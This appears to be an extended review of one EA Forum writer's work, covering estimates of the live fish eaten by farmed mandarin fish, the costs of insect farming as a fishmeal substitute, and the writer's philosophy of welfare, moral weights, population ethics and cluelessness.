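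The effect of catching fewer fish for people to eat is harder to predict. People would probably switch partly to farmed fish, but processors would have fewer heads and trimmings, which now provide about a quarter of all fishmeal. The World Bank's model suggests that the switch to farmed fish would have the larger effect.

### Counting the fish that mandarin fish eat

Chinese farms raise mandarin fish, a predator that usually eats only live prey. In June 2024 St. Jules estimated that these farms feed their mandarin fish 170 to 700 billion live animals a year, nearly all of them young farmed fish, and gave an 80% chance that the true number was in that range. For comparison, *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood et al., 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed for food worldwide in 2019 at 78 to 171 billion.

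The work began with a gap Šimčikas had noticed in Chinese statistics. Hatcheries were producing 1.2 to 1.9 trillion young fish a year, while farms harvested at most 92 billion. Even if only one in five survived, the harvest would account for no more than 460 billion. Restocking of wild fisheries might explain another 50 to 100 billion, which still left hundreds of billions unaccounted for.

St. Jules then based an estimate on how much mandarin fish eat. The model starts with China's 2021 production of 373,954 tonnes of mandarin fish. It assumes that almost all of their food is live, and uses published figures for how much they eat each day as a share of their body weight, which falls as they grow. It also accounts for larger mandarin fish eating larger prey. Finally, it adds the food eaten by mandarin fish that died before harvest, assuming that they ate as much per day as survivors of the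 same age.

St. Jules's central estimate is 400 billion prey fish weighing 1.7 million tonnes in total, or about four grams each. That is about 4.5 kilograms of prey for each kilogram of mandarin fish. The count depends heavily on the average weight. If the total stays at 1.7 million tonnes, lowering the average from ten grams to 2.4 grams raises the count from 170 billion to 700 billion, which is St. Jules's full range.

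Most of the uncertainty about numbers therefore comes from the smallest fish. St. Jules estimates that mandarin fish eat more than half of their prey, by number, in their first 20 to 25 days. FAO's *Consumption of various live foods by mandarin fish* gives a daily intake of 1 to 2 at five to seven days old, rising to 5 to 15 between days 10 and 23. The column heading gives the unit as grams, but these are presumably counts, since a larva half a centimetre long can't eat a gram of fish a day. They add up to roughly 90 to 240 prey by day 26. St. Jules's central estimate works out at nearly 600 for each mandarin fish harvested, including prey eaten by fish that died young, so the two are at least compatible.

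Mood and colleagues mention a much higher figure, about 3 trillion. They multiply 674 million mandarin fish by 4,500, the number of newly hatched carp that farmers stock for each mandarin fish in a system described by the FAO, but they note that the system may not be typical. Many hatchlings must die before anything eats them, and 3 trillion is well above the reported output of all Chinese hatcheries. St. Jules's range is more believable as a count of fish eaten, but it leaves out prey that die before they reach the predator's pond, so the number bred as prey must be higher.

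The prey live for only a few weeks, so St. Jules estimates that 9 to 55 billion are alive at any moment. They probably die inside the predator from lack of oxygen, digestive juices or crushing, possibly over several minutes. General campaigns for plant-based food would barely affect them, because mandarin fish make up only about 0.5% of Chinese aquaculture. Artificial feed looks more promising, and some farms in three provinces already use it. However, mandarin fish have to be trained to accept it, and they refuse to eat if the training fails.

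### Whether insects can replace fishmeal

Investors have put more than $1 billion into farming black soldier fly larvae since 2014. Producers now sell mainly to makers of premium pet food, but they hope the larvae will replace fishmeal in fish farming. In December 2024 Rethink Priorities published a study of four of the largest producers, which concluded that their costs would most likely be too high for this.

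Sagar Shah was the lead author, and the published summary gives his views. It draws heavily on research St. Jules did while working there, but doesn't necessarily reflect St. Jules's latest thinking. Ben Stevenson reviewed the report and checked the calculations.

Shah estimated that producers would have to make dried insects for less than $1,600 a tonne to displace much fishmeal. His median estimate for an average producer was about $3,700. For six existing or planned plants, the medians ran from $2,300 to $6,100, and no plant's 90% range fell entirely below the threshold. These figures assume that every plant runs at full capacity, which is a favourable assumption for an industry short of money. They are also for large plants in Europe and North America that feed the larvae mostly on grain, so a producer in a warmer country with cheap labour and free food waste might do better.

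The industry's finances are consistent with the forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* found that major companies accounting for 37% of all investment had failed or were known to be struggling, and that growth in investment seemed to have stopped. Companies can fail for reasons other than high production costs, and both analyses come from the same organisation. But even Rabobank, which invests in the sector, expected prices to fall only to about $3,000 a tonne by 2030, nearly twice Shah's threshold.

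Rethink Priorities' median projection is a capacity of 221,000 tonnes of dried insects by 2030, less than half of what Rabobank predicted in 2021. A black soldier fly larva weighs 0.1 to 0.2 grams at slaughter and about a third of that when dried. If farms used all of this capacity for black soldier flies, they would kill roughly 3 to 7 trillion larvae a year.

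## Writing on ethics and moral weights on the EA Forum

St. Jules's posts about farmed and wild animals have been more popular on the EA Forum than their posts about philosophy. Of their twenty newest posts as of May 2026, nine were mainly about such animals and had a median score of 54 points. The other eleven were about ethics and the philosophy of mind and had a median score of 31.

The newest of the twenty posts is from 7 January 2025, and St. Jules seems to have written mainly comments since then. St. Jules had 12,149 karma points in April 2025 and gained 521 more over the next thirteen months. Only 32 of those came from the twenty posts, so the rest must have come from comments and older posts.

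In one of their oldest comments, from 24 October 2019, St. Jules argued that, other things equal, it is always rational to choose an outcome in which a preference doesn't exist over one in which it does, even if it is satisfied. On that view, giving someone a new preference and then satisfying it doesn't benefit them.

### Four kinds of welfare

St. Jules's main philosophical work is *Welfare and moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024), a sequence of seven posts. St. Jules drops the Moral Weight Project's assumption of hedonism and distinguishes four things that "welfare" could mean from an individual's own point of view.

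Hedonic states are feelings of pleasure or unpleasantness. Felt desires are urges such as hunger, craving or fear, and their strength might show in how much they draw attention. Belief-like preferences are judgements about what is good, bad, better or worse, as when someone decides that a 10% risk of dying tomorrow is better than a lifetime of severe chronic pain. Choice-based preferences are what someone chooses or would choose.

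St. Jules thinks feelings, desires and judgements may all matter in themselves, but doubts that choices do. They imagine a being that makes plans and carries them out even though nothing feels good or bad to it and it doesn't believe anything matters. If someone thwarted its plans, it is hard to say what the being would have lost. But a being that had no feelings and sincerely judged some things to be important would matter to St. Jules, even though measuring welfare by feelings alone would leave it out.

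St. Jules argues that an unpleasant feeling may already be a judgement that something is bad, since people don't need to reason before they think "that hurts". This is a reply to the many people who accept that animals have feelings but doubt that they make judgements. Rats and pigs can also apparently learn to do something, such as press a lever, whenever they feel anxious, whatever the cause, which is some evidence that they have more general concepts.

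St. Jules gives a 30% to 80% chance that conscious feelings and desires are enough for belief-like preferences, and an 80% to 95% chance that mammals have such feelings and desires. Multiplying these gives a 24% to 76% chance that mammals have belief-like preferences. Because mammals also show more sophisticated abilities, St. Jules raises the range to 40% to 90%, and suggests 30% to 80% for birds. They admit that these figures are fairly arbitrary. The ranges are wide mostly because it is uncertain what should count as a judgement, so further experiments on animals might not narrow them much.

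### Comparing different minds

Even if a chicken and a human both have some kind of welfare, it may be impossible to say exactly how the amounts compare. St. Jules imagines turning one brain into another through a series of small changes. Suppose one change makes a pain between 1 and 4 units worse, and the next makes it between 1 and 3 units milder. Together, they make the pain anywhere from 2 units milder to 3 units worse. If the same two changes happen again, the range widens to between 4 units milder and 6 units worse. Very different brains are many changes apart, so the range for comparing them may be extremely wide or have no limits.

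A commenter agreed that comparisons become more uncertain but saw no point at which they become impossible. For example, the commenter thought one could still say that a random nematode's welfare per unit of time is between 10⁻¹⁷ and 1 times that of an awake person. St. Jules answered that if the true range runs from 0 to 1, it will practically always be indeterminate whether an action affects nematodes or humans more. The commenter treats such a range as a probability distribution that can be averaged, while St. Jules thinks there may be no fact about how likely each value is.

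The average also depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a chicken's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a human's or a hundredth as much. If human welfare is fixed at 1, a chicken is worth 0.505 on average. If chicken welfare is fixed at 1 instead, a human is worth either 1 or 100, which averages to 50.5. A chicken is then worth about 0.02 of a human, about 25 times less than in the first calculation, even though the beliefs are the same.

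*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024) proposes keeping the value of human welfare fixed and using it as the unit, because people know what suffering is from their own case but are uncertain how far animals share it. This usually gives animals a higher priority. It is a good solution if the uncertainty is only about animals. But someone may also be unsure what makes human suffering important, in which case the human unit is not fixed either.

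St. Jules takes up that difficulty in another part of the sequence, on gradations of moral weight. Words such as "conscious" and "suffering" are vague, and one could make them precise in many ways. Each precise version is a standard that an animal either meets or doesn't. Suppose there are only two standards, and you give the first a credence of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Humans meet both, while chickens meet only the first. With moral weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ for welfare under each standard, the expected weights are

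human = 0.8*w*₁ + 0.2*w*₂

chicken = 0.8*w*₁.

With these illustrative numbers, a chicken counts for 80% as much as a human only if the two weights are equal.

| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Chance that chickens meet the second standard | Chicken's weight relative to a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 99.998% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% |

St. Jules doubts that anyone can justify a particular set of weights, so he prefers methods that don't need them, such as dividing resources between moral views or bargaining between them. The last two rows offer animals some protection. Unless you are extremely confident that chickens fail a standard, even giving that standard enormous weight can't make chickens negligible.

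Humans might also fail some standards, since aliens or artificial minds could have a kind of suffering that humans lack and that matters more. St. Jules suggests giving this a probability of at least 1%, but suspects that a being with access to both kinds of experience might not find its own more important than the human kind.

### Illusionism

The idea that consciousness comes in degrees fits illusionism, a theory St. Jules has defended in a Forum comment. Illusionism holds that consciousness exists in some form but has no phenomenal properties, the private and indescribable qualities that many people think experiences have. Illusionists therefore have to explain why people are so convinced that their experiences have these qualities, rather than how a brain produces them. St. Jules called illusionism the only physicalist account that seemed on track both to dissolve the puzzle of consciousness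 and to explain why people find it puzzling.

If phenomenal properties existed, a chicken might either have them or lack them, and its moral weight could depend on that hidden fact. If they don't exist, there are only functions, such as directing attention or keeping track of one's own states, which animals perform to different degrees. Deciding how much is enough for consciousness is then partly a moral question. St. Jules's extreme example is the Windows Task Manager, which could be called conscious only by a very loose standard, because it monitors what a computer is working on, a little as a brain might monitor its own attention.

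Illusionism doesn't settle whether animals should count for more or less. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher whose views were close to illusionism, compared human and animal consciousness to language and birdsong, which suggests a large gap. But St. Jules is sympathetic to the idea that what matters morally is whether things seem good or bad to someone, and things could seem good or bad to many animals.

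### Animals without hedonism

*Animals matter a lot on non-hedonic views* (St. Jules, 2024) combines two comments from a Forum debate about whether to fund animal welfare or global health. It replies to people who think animals matter less if desires or preferences are what count. St. Jules thinks chickens probably have conscious desires and preferences, and there is a decent chance shrimp and insects do too.

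If so, there are several ways to compare animals' desires with human ones. A common measure, such as the effect on attention, might show that animals' desires are at least a modest fraction as strong as ours. Or one could adjust the scales so that every individual has about the same range of welfare, which would favour animals because a given sum of money helps far more of them. If no comparison is possible, nobody can justify favouring either side. This last possibility supports the title less than the others do, because it gives no reason to move money towards animals.

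St. Jules responds to the objection that humans care about some things far more than animals do. Parents will endure terrible suffering for their children, so their desires look very strong compared with their own suffering. St. Jules answers that people who can put up with suffering may just mind it less than animals do, since animals probably can't use reasoning to make pain more bearable.

Using suffering as the unit for measuring preferences also has awkward results among humans. A fanatic who would accept any amount of torture for a cause would count as having stronger preferences than everyone else, so the fanatic's cause would dominate. This is a good objection, but St. Jules points out that it also blocks the argument, made in animals' favour, that people's strong concern about their own suffering shows how much suffering matters.

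### Radical empathy and people who might not exist

St. Jules had begun to doubt hedonism by November 2020. St. Jules wrote that if a farmer separates a cow from her calf and both are distressed, the right response is to reunite them, because drugging them until they feel better wouldn't give them what they want. St. Jules developed this idea in *Radical empathy* (St. Jules, 2025), a sequence with posts from 6 and 7 January 2025 that defends "object views", on which what matters is the thing someone cares about rather than the feeling of caring or being satisfied. On such a view, death can be bad because it takes away what a person cares about, and grief doesn't necessarily make a life worse.

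In one example, a woman named Alice adopts a boy, Bobby, after his parents die. She loves him and is glad he is alive, but for his sake she would prefer that his parents had survived, even though she would then never have met him. St. Jules thinks her love for Bobby is therefore a reason to save his parents. Counting the satisfaction of her love as a benefit would give the opposite answer. The view in the 2019 comment would also favour saving them, but only because it treats her love as a preference that might go unsatisfied, a reason Alice would reject. Judged by that preference alone, it would be just as good if Bobby died too.

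The argument extends to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular individuals. Actualism adds that we should judge each choice by the concerns of those who exist if we make it. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, Mia. If they have her and she is miserable, she has reason to wish they hadn't. If she is happy, she has no complaint, and if they don't have her, nobody misses the happy life. The couple therefore have a reason not to create a miserable child, but no reason, for the child's own sake, to create a happy one.

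Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It weakens the case for preventing human extinction, since people who never exist can't regret it. Some of the case remains, because extinction could also kill people alive now and frustrate what they care about.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that any good argument against creating a life of suffering should also count in favour of creating a flourishing one. St. Jules replies that the actualist argument has no such counterpart, because only people who exist can object to an outcome. This reply depends on looking for objections, and St. Jules had noted in January 2020 that replacing "worse" with "better" in the argument's principle would give a different asymmetry. Someone who thinks Mia's gladness to be alive matters as much as her regret would have no reason to start from objections.

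Actualism gets harder with three options. In this example, the numbers measure how well each person's life goes, and nonexistence counts as zero for anyone who exists under the option being judged.

| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Doesn't exist |
| B | 11 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

A simple version, weak actualism, tests each option by the total for the people who exist in it. Option A fails because Ann would be better off in B. Option B fails because Ann and Ben would have a total of 14 in C, compared with 12 in B. Only C passes, so Ann must give up three units so that Ben can exist, even though he would not have missed his life if he had never existed. With enough extra people, this reasoning can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very good lives.

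St. Jules calls the simple version short-sighted and proposes reasoning backwards from where each objection would lead. In A, Ann would like to move to B, but the same reasoning then leads from B to C, where she has only 7, so she has no reason to leave A. St. Jules mentions an unpublished draft on this approach, and it is not yet clear how well the approach handles larger cases.

The solution's drawback is that it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a comparison between two options shouldn't depend on a third. A would lose to B if C were unavailable, so adding C changes how A and B compare. In a comment posted between October and November 2026, St. Jules defended such violations as a plausible way around the impossibility theorems in population ethics, which show that no theory can satisfy every attractive principle at once. If a theory explains why the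 third option matters, that option isn't irrelevant. In the example, C is relevant because B leads to it, though people who could firmly commit to B might reasonably disagree.

### Making a difference

A post from 21 December 2024 is about people who want to be fairly sure that their own actions do some good. They compare each action with doing nothing and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) had shown that such preferences can lead people to choose options with plainly worse odds, which conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

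St. Jules illustrates the problem with a tornado. Suppose there is a 50% chance of one whether or not you act, but acting changes the cases in which it happens, so you prevent a tornado half the time and cause one the other half. If losses count twice as much as gains, acting scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so you should do nothing, even though a tornado is equally likely either way. The rule could forbid nearly every action, because almost all actions have unpredictable effects like these.

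One repair is to rank the possible results of each option from worst to best before comparing them. Acting and doing nothing are then equal. St. Jules admits that this gives up part of the original idea, because the comparison no longer reflects what you would change in each case.

Another fix is to use each option in turn as the standard of comparison, but this can favour long shots. For example, one option might save one life for certain, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Compared with the long shot, the safe choice risks losing almost a million lives, so it fails under a rule that gives especially heavy weight to large losses. Someone who adopted the rule out of caution might then have to favour work on the far future or on invertebrates.

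### Cluelessness and bracketing

Unlike in the tornado case, often nobody knows the odds. Cluelessness is being unable to say, even in expectation, whether an action's total effects are good or bad, and St. Jules had become unable to say this about fishing. In comments posted by October 2026, St. Jules asked another user whether, on that user's view, any action they had ever taken was better than the alternative. The examples included breathing, not kicking a puppy when nobody would know, and ending the suffering of a snail you have already stepped on.

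One response is to rule out only those options that aren't best under any probability you consider reasonable. St. Jules tested a version of this with three bets. One pays 60 for certain, another pays 100 if some claim is true, and the third pays 100 if it is false. Each bet is uniquely best at some probability, so if you have no idea how likely the claim is, you can't rule any of them out. But tossing a coin between the two risky bets has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability, which is worse than the certain 60. Choosing at random among the remaining bets is therefore not a safe way to decide.

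Bracketing goes further and sets aside effects you can't assess, so that you can act on the rest. In a bottom-up version, you consider one individual at a time, drop everyone for whom you can't say which option is better, and add up the effects on those who remain.

St. Jules expects bracketing to rarely guide action in practice, because almost any decision changes which people and animals will later be born. If someone would exist only under option A and have a good life, A may be clearly better for that individual, so bracketing keeps them in the sum. But option B brings huge numbers of other individuals into existence. The sum then contains vast effects in both directions, leaving you clueless again about which option is better.

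Their proposed solution is to match possible individuals across outcomes, treating someone who would exist under A as the counterpart of someone who would exist under B. If you can't say which of the two would be better off, you can drop both. St. Jules bases the matching on shared causes. Alice is the same person as yesterday because her brain passed on her memories and dispositions, and this is a matter of degree. Two humans share more recent ancestors with each other than either does with a chicken, so they are better counterparts. Two puppies that a breeder might produce for the same buyer share a cause because both would result from the buyer's decision.

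The matching is useful, but it weakens the reason individuals mattered. Most people don't think a gain to one person makes up for another person's loss just because the two share ancestors. St. Jules also found a gap in the proposal, which is that some individuals under A may clearly be better or worse off than the average one under B, so they wouldn't drop out. Removing matched pairs one by one also changes the average for the rest, so the verdict might depend on which pair is removed first.

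Another user had suggested treating a tiny probability of severe suffering as a less serious kind of harm, which could make more comparisons possible. St. Jules agreed that it probably would, but used factory-farmed chickens to illustrate a problem. Which chicken hatches depends on which sperm fertilises an egg, so no particular future chicken is likely to exist. Suppose a decision adds a million factory-farmed chickens a year, drawn from a trillion possible ones. Each possible chicken faces a one-in-a-million risk, so a view that discounts such small risks would treat the harm to each as minor, even though a million chickens are certain to suffer.

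Most animal welfare work would lose its importance in the same way, because it takes effect so slowly that it helps only animals not yet conceived. One could set the threshold low enough to include chickens over the next few years while still discounting individuals in the far future, who are much less likely to exist. St. Jules doubted that an ethical view should depend on such details. Treating whichever chickens hatch as counterparts would avoid the problem, but St. Jules conceded that their objection already relied on such intuitions and so came close to begging the question.

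St. Jules was also unsure how to divide up the effects before deciding which to ignore. In a case about someone at risk from broken glass, they objected to putting nearly all the remaining harms and benefits into a single item. Listing particular ways the person might benefit could make those benefits seem less reasonable to ignore, and a different grouping could change which effects are ignored. St. Jules wrote that if a theory almost never guided action, they would move on to others that might.
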